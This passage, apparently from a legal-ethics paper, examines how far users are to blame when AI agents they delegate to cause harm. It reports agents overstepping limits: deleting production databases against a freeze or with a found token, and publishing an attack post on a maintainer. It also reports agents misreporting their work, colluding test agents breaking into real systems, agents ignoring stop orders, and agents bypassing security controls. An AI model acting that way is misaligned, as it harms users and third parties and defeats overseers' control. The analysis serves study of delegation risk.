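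People may also blame Ruth more than Alan because the accident makes the danger look more obvious than it was beforehand. That is a mistake about what she knew, and correcting it would reduce the difference in blame without requiring a theory of luck.

Williams was more interested in people like Joan. He described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called "agent-regret", which a bystander doesn't, and he may want to make amends. Other people will try to console him, but would think less of him if he shrugged off the death at once. Joan did nothing wrong, and the clinic has no good reason to resent her. But she started the agent that destroyed the clinic's records, and it would be natural for her to spend the weekend helping the receptionist call patients.

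## What incident reports show about the harm users can foresee

It is fair to blame Colin, the office manager who clicked past the developer's warning, only if reading it would have told him something useful. In *Roe v Minister of Health*, the textbook warning that would have helped the anaesthetist was published four years after the accident. Users of AI agents have had to learn mostly from other people's accidents. How much they could have learned depends on details that headlines usually omit, such as what the earlier user asked for and what access the agent had.

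### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. The University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that he asked the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts, which he also kept on Replit. He then declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing was to change, but the agent deleted the live database. The deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

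The agent told Lemkin it couldn't undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and Replit recovered the data. The loss was mainly Lemkin's own, so the case is more useful as a warning to later users than as an example of harm to others.

Lemkin's instruction was clear, and the agent did not follow it. But according to Tom's Hardware, he had already complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data". After a week of these problems, he had reason to doubt that a typed instruction would prevent another unauthorised change. He later asked how anyone could use the agent in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". His question is close to the test for unfit instruments in section 307 of the Second Restatement. If the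 database had held a customer's only records, his earlier complaints would have been the best evidence that he could have foreseen the harm.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, is much closer to the dental software firm. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote that Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had taken nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it.

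The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to a summary on bubbles.town, it ran into a problem with its login details and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It found the token it needed, a digital key that lets software act on an account, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the same token could also delete live data, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation. Railway also kept the backups on the volume that the agent deleted.

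PocketOS eventually got its data back. In the meantime its customers had more than 30 hours of disruption, and some effectively had to stop doing business, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports.

Accounts differ on how much access the company had given the agent. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says PocketOS let it work with production-level access. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the company hadn't realised what the token could do. Both may be right, since a firm can grant access without knowing it. Crane, the founder, blamed "systemic failures" at two suppliers, but he had angry customers and so had a reason to blame others. The Verge also advises caution because some of the details came from the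 chatbot. The agent's "confession", which listed the safety rules it had broken, needs the same caution because agents write such explanations afterwards, when asked, and they may not reflect what caused the mistake.

Nine months after Lemkin's posts, a software company could foresee that a coding agent might delete live data by mistake. PocketOS was less likely to foresee that an agent working in a staging environment would search for a token to the live system, but under *Hughes v Lord Advocate* it could be liable without foreseeing exactly how the harm would happen. Its stronger argument is that it took a precaution by keeping the agent in staging. Whether that was enough depends on whether a careful small firm would have checked what its tokens allowed and where it had left them.

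Brinsa (2026) objects in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that calling an agent "rogue" does not explain how it got the power to do harm. At PocketOS, the agent had that power because Railway issued a token that could do far more than manage web addresses, and PocketOS left it where the agent could read it. The agent then used the token.

### Agents that dealt with strangers

Two accidents in 2026 involved people who had not agreed to deal with an AI. *Acting with AI* uses the first as a hard case for its contractor analogy. It involved Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his explanation that the project had been receiving many poor contributions from AI agents, and so required any new code to involve a human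 who understood the changes. When an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change, he closed the request as a matter of routine. The agent responded with a 1,100-word post attacking him.

The person running the agent later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog frequently about its work. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and the operator switched between several models from different companies. The operator did not read the post before the agent published it. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

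OpenClaw agents have a "soul" file that describes their character. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. It prohibited being unpleasant or leaking private information, and allowed everything else. The operator said they didn't know when the line about not standing down was added. The agent could have added it, because OpenClaw's standard template invites the agent to rewrite the file, as The Decoder explains.

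Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, and he was the post's target, but he gives evidence both for and against the explanation he favors. If the operator directed the attack, the case is ordinary defamation and does not involve delegation.

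Even if the operator didn't ask for the attack, they could have foreseen it. Anyone who gave a new employee a public blog, told them never to back down and refused to check their replies would expect trouble, even if they knew of no previous scandal. Such instructions could easily lead the agent to unfairly attack someone who had disagreed with it. Shambaugh calls the case the first of its kind, and OpenClaw had been available for about two weeks, but that would excuse the operator only if earlier accidents were the only way to learn of the danger, as with the invisible cracks in *Roe*. The Decoder reports that about a quarter of commenters believed the agent's version of events.

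The operator's conduct afterwards is harder to excuse. They saw the hostile reaction, told the agent "you should act more professional", and kept it running for six days after the post appeared. There has been at least one similar case, in which an agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the volunteer Wikipedia editors who had blocked it (404 Media, *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*).

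The second accident began in September 2026, when Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, handle his sales on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes him as saying that he went into it "like a guinea pig". He entered his address as the pickup location, and when Muse asked for permission to deal with his Marketplace messages, he chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time".

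Muse agreed a low price with a buyer and sent him Robb's address. The buyer arrived that night with his wife and daughter and messaged that he was outside. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", although Robb was away and knew nothing about the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says the buyer thought throughout that he was talking to Robb. Constantin's *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (2026) reports that the buyer gave up after about 20 minutes and left Robb a negative rating.

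A wasted evening is a small harm, but if Robb had shared his flat with somebody hiding from a violent former partner, the same message could have put that person in danger.

Robb and Meta disagree about whose mistake it was. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, first said that in similar reports the company had investigated, Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was at the door. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that the standing permission covered a reply template containing the address, and that Singleton found "no breach of privacy controls".

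Robb could have foreseen some of this, because a seller expects a buyer to get the pickup location eventually, and "always" is a strong word. But he didn't expect that permission to answer messages would also let Muse accept an offer and invite someone to his home. An ordinary person could easily misunderstand the prompt this way, and Robb says Meta promised to make it clearer.

Robb then told Muse to keep his address private and had friends test whether it would. By his account, which Bot Mutiny relays, Muse still gave five people the address. This time the instruction was clear, so the fault looks like Meta's. If Robb had kept using Muse for sales after that test, he could no longer have claimed to be surprised when it disclosed his address again.

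### Break-ins during developers' own tests

In the largest incident of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face in July. No ordinary user was involved. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with one another and that about 700 joined the attack.

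Anthropic's models also compromised real systems during tests that month or earlier, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner about how the company had set up the test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in both companies' incidents the models seemed to be trying to complete their assigned evaluations rather than pursue goals of their own.

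The most relevant point for a small business is that an agent can hurt somebody while trying to finish its job, without turning against its user. The incidents also show that experts can be wrong about what their agents can reach, which should make an office manager less confident about the limits of an agent's cloud login. They don't show how often an agent would do anything similar while sorting invoices, because OpenAI had set its agents hacking tasks, and few users will ever do that.

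### What users report when nothing dramatic happens

A large collection of ordinary complaints is a better guide to everyday trouble than news stories. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts from eight forums about AI and coding, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent acting for a user departs from the user's expectations about how to do the task. They excluded general grumbling and cases where the agent wasn't capable enough.

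The researchers read posts by hand to draft a list of failures, then used an AI model to search for kinds they had missed. The final list had 23 categories in seven groups. Another AI-based classifier then sorted the whole collection and found 6,623 separate instances of failure in 4,367 posts. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of 95 posts themselves, about 95% of the classifier's labels were right, but it had missed about a third of the failures they found.

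| Group of failures | Instances | Share | Most common category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 1,921 | 29.0% | Running on without progress |
| Not following instructions or plans | 1,778 | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 1,148 | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took |
| Overstepping its authority | 1,037 | 15.7% | Acting outside the task |
| Social failures | 449 | 6.8% | Expressing too much certainty |
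| Exposure of information | 163 | 2.5% | (single category) |
| Gaming the measure of success | 127 | 1.9% | (single category) |

Most of these failures wasted the user's time or money and hurt nobody else. The categories most likely to affect outsiders are acting outside the task (498 instances), taking a consequential step without asking (276), exposing information (163) and bypassing a security control (88). Together they make up about 15% of the total. The study defines failure by what the user expected, so this figure doesn't measure harm to third parties. The rental businesses that couldn't trade while PocketOS was down would appear in the study only if PocketOS had posted about them.

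Ignoring an explicit instruction accounts for 863 instances, or 13%, and departing from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved, accounts for another 763. Failure to follow instructions or plans is therefore a common complaint, and the violation of Lemkin's freeze was an extreme example. The problem may be getting rarer, since its share of complaints fell from about 31% to 21% over the period. But the share could also have fallen because complaints about stopping and resources grew.

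In July and August 2026 the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents. Each read short scenarios illustrating five of the categories, based on real Reddit reports, and said whether they had experienced that failure, thought it plausible, or thought it implausible. Of the 365 answers, 187 were "experienced", 114 "plausible" and 64 "implausible". In more than four out of five answers, then, users had experienced the failure or thought it plausible. In the rest, people who regularly delegated to agents thought a kind of failure implausible even though other users had already reported it.

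The survey participants also tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice. Across the categories, the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Bypassing a security control was rated most severe, at 4.24 out of 5, followed by exposure of information at 4.14. If their impressions are right, a user who relies on watching the agent and stepping in will catch mainly the less serious mistakes. This supports the argument that users should take most of their care before the agent starts.

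Experiencing a failure seemed to make people more relaxed. Participants who had experienced one rated it as less serious than those who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that they could repair the damage, or the damage may have happened to be minor.

The survey can't show what the average office manager knows. Mittal and colleagues deliberately chose experienced users, 45% of whom worked in software engineering and 32% in research. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, so the finding that just one of 14 had experienced an information exposure is very uncertain.

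### What developers tell users

A developer's warning is better evidence than a news story of what a user should have known, because the user received the warning. The statements that came with these products tend to describe the user's controls in more detail than the accidents those controls might prevent.

Meta told people in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that each of them "stays in control of their Muse" and decides how much access it gets. But Meta's launch announcement (2026) also promised "no learning curve", which makes it difficult for the company to blame users for not having learned how to use Muse.

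Meta also says that Muse checks with users before sensitive actions. According to SiliconANGLE, the system first looks for an existing policy that authorises the action, and asks the user only if it can't find one. Robb's choice of "Allow Always" gave Muse such a policy, so it did not have to ask him again about his messages. Someone who had heard only that Muse asks before doing anything sensitive would have expected it to ask.

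Under OpenAI's instructions for its "dots", a set of always-on agents, a user can stop a dot from sharing memory with ChatGPT. Sataua reports that this doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received, which the user must request separately. Veronica Rivera, a researcher at Georgia Tech, told her that using an agent is "similar to handing someone your keys and a to-do list". The comparison describes access well, but it leaves out that the agent can keep a user's data after the user stops sharing it.

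The OpenClaw template given to the agent includes the line "This file is yours to evolve," which is a warning to any user who reads it that the agent's character may change. The MJ Rathbun file also included an instruction for the agent to inform the user if it changed anything. An operator who relied on that instruction and then discouraged the agent from asking questions made the warning much less useful.

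Freedom of the Press Foundation, an independent group that teaches journalists about digital security, also warns in *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* that agents may behave unexpectedly after people give them access to personal data. A journalist who follows the group has probably seen such a warning, but someone who downloaded Muse to sell a pram probably hasn't.

### Sorting the accidents by cause

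Four causes recur in these cases: a vague goal from the user, an agent that disobeyed a clear instruction, more access than the task needed, and a badly designed product. Users set the goal and usually grant the access, so vague goals and excessive access can clearly be traced to them. Disobedience and design faults can be traced first to the developer or another supplier.

| Accident | Vague goal | Clear instruction disobeyed | Excessive access | Product fault |
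|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No | Yes, the freeze | Yes, it could delete live data | Yes, the freeze didn't stop it |
| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | Yes | Arguably, the rule against being unpleasant | Yes, it could publish unread posts | Possibly, the self-editing template |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | No | Possibly, by the agent's own account | Yes, through a token it found | Yes, no confirmation before deletion |
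| Muse keyboard sale, September 2026 | Partly | No | Yes, the standing permission | Yes, the unclear prompt |
| Muse after Robb's ban | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

Five entries are far too few to support statistics, but excessive access contributed to at least four of them, while only one accident clearly began with a vague goal. On this evidence, the office manager made a bigger mistake by providing the login than by telling the AI only to "cut our cloud bill," though the short instruction is easier to notice.

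Users who give an agent too much access aren't always careless. Lemkin and the MJ Rathbun operator knew roughly what their agents could do, whereas PocketOS apparently did not, and Robb misunderstood what he was allowing. For PocketOS and Robb, the question under section 307 would be whether reasonable inquiries would have revealed the danger. A company that keeps other businesses' records can be expected to check what its tokens allow. It is much more demanding to expect Robb, who was selling a keyboard, to realize that permission to reply included permission to invite a stranger to his home.

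The first time an agent ignores a clear instruction, its user can reasonably blame the developer. But a user who has seen this happen, or has read that it is a common complaint, knows that the instruction may not work. If that user still relies on "delete nothing without asking" to protect a customer's only records, they have chosen to take the risk that the agent will ignore it.

### What a user in late 2026 should expect

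These accounts can make a kind of harm foreseeable, but they can't establish its probability, which is P in the Hand formula. Muse had 3 million downloads within about a week of its release. If each of those users gave it ten tasks, it did 30 million. A hundred accidents like Robb's would then be a rate of one in 300,000, while 3,000 unreported accidents would be one in 10,000. The news coverage would look much the same in both cases. In the earlier worked example, whether the firm needed a backup depended on how often its agent failed, which it couldn't learn from accounts like these, however many there were.

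The stories also come from unusual people, who had reasons to publish them and audiences ready to share them. Lemkin had a following among software entrepreneurs, Robb makes videos about technology, and Shambaugh writes well and had a blog. A receptionist whose agent sent a patient's test results to the wrong address would be more likely to apologise and keep it quiet.

Even so, by December 2026 it seems reasonable to expect a business that lets an agent delete data to foresee that the agent will one day delete the wrong data. The dental software firm would find it hard to deny this after PocketOS, because the victim was a similar company and the technology press reported the story widely. In June 2025, before Lemkin's posts, the firm could have said it knew of no such accident, but that defence would still have been weak, since people were deleting the wrong files long before AI agents existed.

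Anyone who lets an agent publish or send messages in their name should expect it sometimes to be rude or to disclose information they gave it for another purpose. Heyneman's sponsorship and Robb's lowball sale make unwanted commitments foreseeable too. But if an office agent organised hundreds of other agents to attack a company, an ordinary user could fairly say that nothing in their experience or the agent's instructions had suggested it.

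Private users are the hardest to judge, because a published warning doesn't prove that they saw it. Robb set up his sale on 24 September, two days after Muse's release in the United States. Singleton's reply suggests that Meta had already looked into similar reports, but Robb had no obvious way of knowing about them. By contrast, the brother who asks an agent to tidy the shared family album knows that tidying usually involves throwing things away and that some of the photographs are his sister's, even if he has never heard of Replit or PocketOS.

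## Which precautions users can take and how well they work

The brother who knows that tidying an album means throwing photographs away still needs a way to protect his sister's photographs. A duty of care can require only what a user can reasonably do. Some precautions against an agent's mistakes take a few minutes before the agent starts. Others require the user to watch the agent for as long as it runs, and researchers who measured users' attention in 2026 mostly got discouraging results.

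### Choosing the agent

Trying out an agent on a dummy account takes perhaps an afternoon, and agents differ enough to make this worthwhile. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of an AI model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The tests covered 69 kinds of routine technical job, such as deleting old test data, with each instruction written in 32 versions, from precise to very vague. One combination stopped to ask the user a question in 44.5% of runs, another in only 1.7%. The harness also made a difference, as the same OpenAI model asked three times as often in OpenAI's own harness as in a rival's.

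Published test scores are less helpful than they seem. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, and the two that did best with complete instructions came fourth and fifth when the instructions had gaps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems with almost identical accuracy, but to reach the same reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's cases and 39.2% of the other's.

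An office manager can use a dummy file to test whether an agent asks before deleting files, something the manager can't learn from an advertisement. No one seems to have measured well whether users who run this test have fewer accidents.

### Stating the goal and its limits

Ji and colleagues varied three parts of each instruction while keeping the correct action the same. They counted a "safe success" when the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. These are the results for runs in which the agent acted:

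| Part of the instruction | Safe success with the clearest wording | Safe success with the vaguest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Which object to act on | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| What to do | 50.9% | 29.4% |

The third part was how much damage a mistake could do. Safe success was 42.4% when the instruction described a contained system and 43.0% when it described a shared or live one, so adding "be careful, this is live" probably helps little. Naming the exact object helps a lot, and Ji and colleagues call it "the cheapest lever a user controls". The effect may differ in size in newer products, because the models they tested were not among the best available by late 2026 and the agents ran without an approval step.

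Users also need to state the limits on what an agent may do. Huang and colleagues tested agents on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs, and varied how completely the instructions stated those limits. Agents stayed within the limits in 98.7% of runs when the instructions were complete, 46.6% when the limits were ambiguous, and 4.7% when the user left them out. Because the agents were never told the omitted limits, the 4.7% reflects how rarely they guess what a user would forbid, not how often they disobey. They finished the task about as often in all three conditions, so a user who checks only whether the task was finished would not notice that the agent had crossed a limit.

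An agent may also fail to infer a limit from what it sees. *SEAM* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model broke a limit in at least 92.6% of runs when the limit appeared only on a screen and the user had not mentioned it. An agent might likewise fail to act on a calendar entry saying that the clinic is closed for two weeks.

Huang and colleagues found that agents rarely asked about missing limits. They estimated that complete answers to the questions agents did ask would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but would raise compliance only from 4.7% to 9.4% where the limits were missing. Ji and colleagues similarly found that agents asked more often when they couldn't tell which object the user meant, but not when the stakes were higher.

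Answers also become less useful as a task progresses. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that clarifying the goal was of almost no use once an agent had done 10% of the task, though details about its inputs stayed useful until about halfway. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levels off or falls as the number of questions grows.

Users should tell an agent their limits without waiting to be asked, but nobody can list them all. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often didn't mention a brand until they saw it choosing the wrong one.

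### The cloud-bill instruction, rewritten

Instead of "cut our cloud bill", a careful office manager might type:

> Find ways to cut our cloud bill and send me a list. Don't delete, stop or change anything. Look only at servers and storage labelled "test". Leave customer databases alone, even if they look unused. For each saving, give the exact name, the monthly cost and your reason for thinking nobody needs it. If you can't tell who owns something, ask me.

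The manager would check the list, phone anyone whose data might be on it, and send a second instruction naming the items to delete. This takes perhaps 15 minutes plus the phone calls, and the only technical knowledge the manager needs is how the firm labels its storage. The firm may also miss savings it would have made under the original instruction.

| Possible failure | Does the new wording prevent it? |
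|---|---|
| The agent mistakes a holiday for disuse | Usually, since it may not touch customer databases |
| The agent picks a drastic way to save money | Usually, since it may only make a list |
| Somebody has labelled a live database "test" | Only if the manager's check reveals it |
| The agent ignores the ban on deleting, as Replit's agent did | No |
| The agent loses track of the ban during a long job | No |
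| The agent finds a more powerful login, as at PocketOS | No |

An agent can lose a ban during a long session because harnesses shorten long sessions by summarising them. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes summaries that kept the goal but dropped the ban, after which some agents broke it while still posting confident status messages. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents became less likely to follow "don't" rules as sessions went on but kept following "do" rules, although it tested this with arbitrary formatting rules. Starting a fresh session for each job and repeating the bans is an easy partial remedy.

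Adding more rules can backfire. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word file of rules. Two of the rules conflicted on the study's tasks, and one agent's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because it followed the rule that the tests didn't reward.

### Limiting access and spending, and keeping backups

A limit that software enforces works even if the agent has forgotten the instruction. Dhuri also placed a filter between three of the agents and a mock online service. Agents tried to get past it in 5 of 90 steps, and it blocked all 11 of their requests. An error in the set-up prevented Dhuri from testing whether the written rules alone would have changed the agents' behavior there. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports that in 20% to 78% of runs, agents without hard-coded limits broke rules that software could have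 enforced. Adding the limits made those violations impossible and left the agents at least as useful.

For the dental software firm, the equivalent is a login that can't delete customer databases. Creating it may take an hour and a call to the cloud company's support desk. Restricting access takes more work for a firm that keeps giving its agent new kinds of tasks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes (closed environments for agents) as safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Even professionals often skip this step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 53% said they restricted access.

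Better products could make it easier to grant an agent narrow permissions. In a study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that participants granted narrow permissions 3.5 times as often when the prompt was designed to offer them. The brother with the photo album doesn't need a special product, because he can give the agent a copy of the album.

Access limits don't prevent some mistakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed the task. For example, an agent with permission to send emails can send a rude one. Spending caps have a similar weakness. A $100 prepaid card would have stopped Heyneman's agent from paying for the Davos sponsorship, but not from agreeing to it. There seems to be no good measurement of how much harm spending caps prevent.

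No one seems to have measured how backups affect accidents with agents either, but a backup turns a permanent loss of data into a temporary one. It can't unsend a message or recover the business that PocketOS's customers lost. Most non-experts can arrange a backup, and the most important question for them to ask the supplier is whether the agent's login can also delete it.

### Approving irreversible steps

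Many products ask the user to approve an agent's actions one at a time, but people who see hundreds of these prompts stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless actions, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

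Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic was making the case for its own check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so people with something to lose might do better. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

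The results were better in an experiment with people who don't work in software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the request.

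Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting, and reading private information. Their rules blocked about 20 percentage points less. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions that the agent asked about. "Never" blocked all 31 excessive actions it covered. Yan assigned some late recruits directly to this group, so the comparison is not fully random. Still, an outright ban is sensible for anyone who already knows that an agent should not delete something.

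The two experiments are too different to compare 13.6% with 59.6% directly, but a few plain questions are surely easier to answer than yet another technical command after dozens of others. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical prompt shows a raw command on a single line.

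Before the study in *Options, Not Clicks*, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. Robb's choice of that button for Muse was therefore quite ordinary. Developers can expect users to make this choice, although being common doesn't make it careful.

People seem to pay more attention to a whole plan than to individual requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests, though some of those rejections must be matters of taste. The rewritten cloud-bill instruction therefore gives the manager one list to approve.

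Knowing about accidents doesn't appear to make people review an agent's actions more closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after they controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. News of PocketOS may therefore lead courts to expect more care from users without making users more careful.

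### Watching and stopping

Watching an agent takes up much of the time that delegation was meant to save. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's work contained an error that passed all the visible checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors, or 39%. The six beginners fixed 16.7% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. In 79% of the failures, the participant was confident that the work met the requirements. Participants spent nearly eleven minutes on average when they caught an error and just under six when they missed one.

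Participants did better in a second round, after seeing their earlier results, so practice with feedback may help. An office manager reading a technical log is in roughly the same position as the beginners, but gets no feedback. Many professionals also find the work hard. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

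Stopping an agent takes almost no effort, but the user has to notice the problem in time, and PocketOS's agent did its damage in nine seconds. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete messages from her inbox and ignore her order to stop. Withdrawing the agent's login is more reliable than typing "stop", and a non-expert can learn how to do it before starting. Refusing a single request is less effective, because agents usually look for another way to finish the job. No one appears to have reliably measured how often users stop an agent before it does harm.

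### Selbst, Elish and the person nearest the machine

If people catch so few errors, negligence law may not be able to expect them to catch more. Selbst argued in 2020 that AI might make the usual negligence analysis unworkable. People value decision-assistance tools because they find patterns that humans can't see, so a user often can't tell a mistake from an insight. Harm from a mistake then becomes unforeseeable in practice. Negligence law doesn't make anyone pay for harm that more care would not have prevented, so injured people would regularly lose their cases, even if AI reduced the total number of injuries.

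Selbst also pointed to the limits of human attention, new security weaknesses and biased results. Courts normally learn what careful use looks like as a technology becomes familiar. Selbst doubted this would happen quickly enough with AI, because companies keep their systems secret and change them so fast. He thought legislation might have to require more transparent systems.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish wrote about the opposite mistake of blaming the user too readily. Her term "moral crumple zone" compares a human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Htin's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was watching a television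 show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin argues that people's attention inevitably drifts when they monitor a machine that nearly always works. That is a good reason not to rely on such monitoring, but it excuses the driver less than it would excuse someone who had tried to watch the road.

AI agents have weakened Selbst's point about foreseeability, because anyone can recognise a deleted database as harm, whereas a doctor may be unable to recognise a wrong diagnosis. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies the reasoning of *Hughes v Lord Advocate* to agents. It argues that, after published accidents, a deployer ought to know that agents can take unauthorised, irreversible actions, and that an agent's unpredictability is no defence. Selbst's argument still applies when the agent only gives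 advice, for example if it wrongly lists a database as abandoned and the manager cannot check.

His concerns about attention and security have become more pressing. An agent can take hundreds of steps while its user is away for a few minutes, and outsiders can hide instructions in the files and web pages it reads.

Elish's idea fits some users better than others. A user who clicks "approve" on the sixtieth technical prompt of the day has very little control, while one who chose the agent, gave it the login and went without a backup had full control over those decisions. At a small firm, the same person may do both. But if the director of the dental software firm had made those decisions and left the office manager to click through the prompts, most of the blame should go to the director.

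### Care at the start and continuous supervision

Preparation also does better than supervision under the Hand formula. The better agent with narrow access carried an expected loss of $10 a job. If the manager's time costs $30 an hour, spending an hour to create a login that can't delete customer databases costs 30 cents a job over a hundred jobs and removes nearly all of that loss. Watching each job for half an hour costs $15 and would prevent a loss of only $3.90 if the manager caught 39% of mistakes, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did. The firm would therefore be negligent if it skipped the login, but not if it let the agent run unwatched.

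When the same agent had access to every customer's data, the expected loss was $250 a job. Watching it would then cost $15 and prevent about $98 in losses, so a firm with neither a backup nor a restricted login would have to watch, even though the manager would miss most mistakes. Once the restricted login is in place, watching for deletions prevents little further loss. The manager's attention is better spent on harm that no setting can block or undo, such as a tactless reply to a customer. Reading a reply before the agent sends it takes a minute.

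## How people use vague instructions and how others judge them

Backups and restricted logins help users who want to avoid harm. But the landlord who told an agent to "sort out the flat", and took care not to ask how, wanted the harm done without having to order it. A court that sees only the instruction may struggle to tell this landlord from an office manager who gave a vague instruction in a hurry. Experiments give some idea of how often people are vague on purpose to avoid blame, and how much blame they avoid.

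### Cheating at dice through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) report 13 experiments on this question in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. More than 8,000 people took part, according to a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

The basic task is a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning one cent per point reported. Everybody saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

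In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Those who used the program had one of three ways to instruct it.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to specify | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each number | 95% |
| A program following rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
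| A program trained on examples | One of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved almost identically to participants in the first. Rahwan's explanation is that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". Participants who turn a dial towards profit can cheat without putting the lie into words, whereas those who write rules have to state that the program should report a one as a six.

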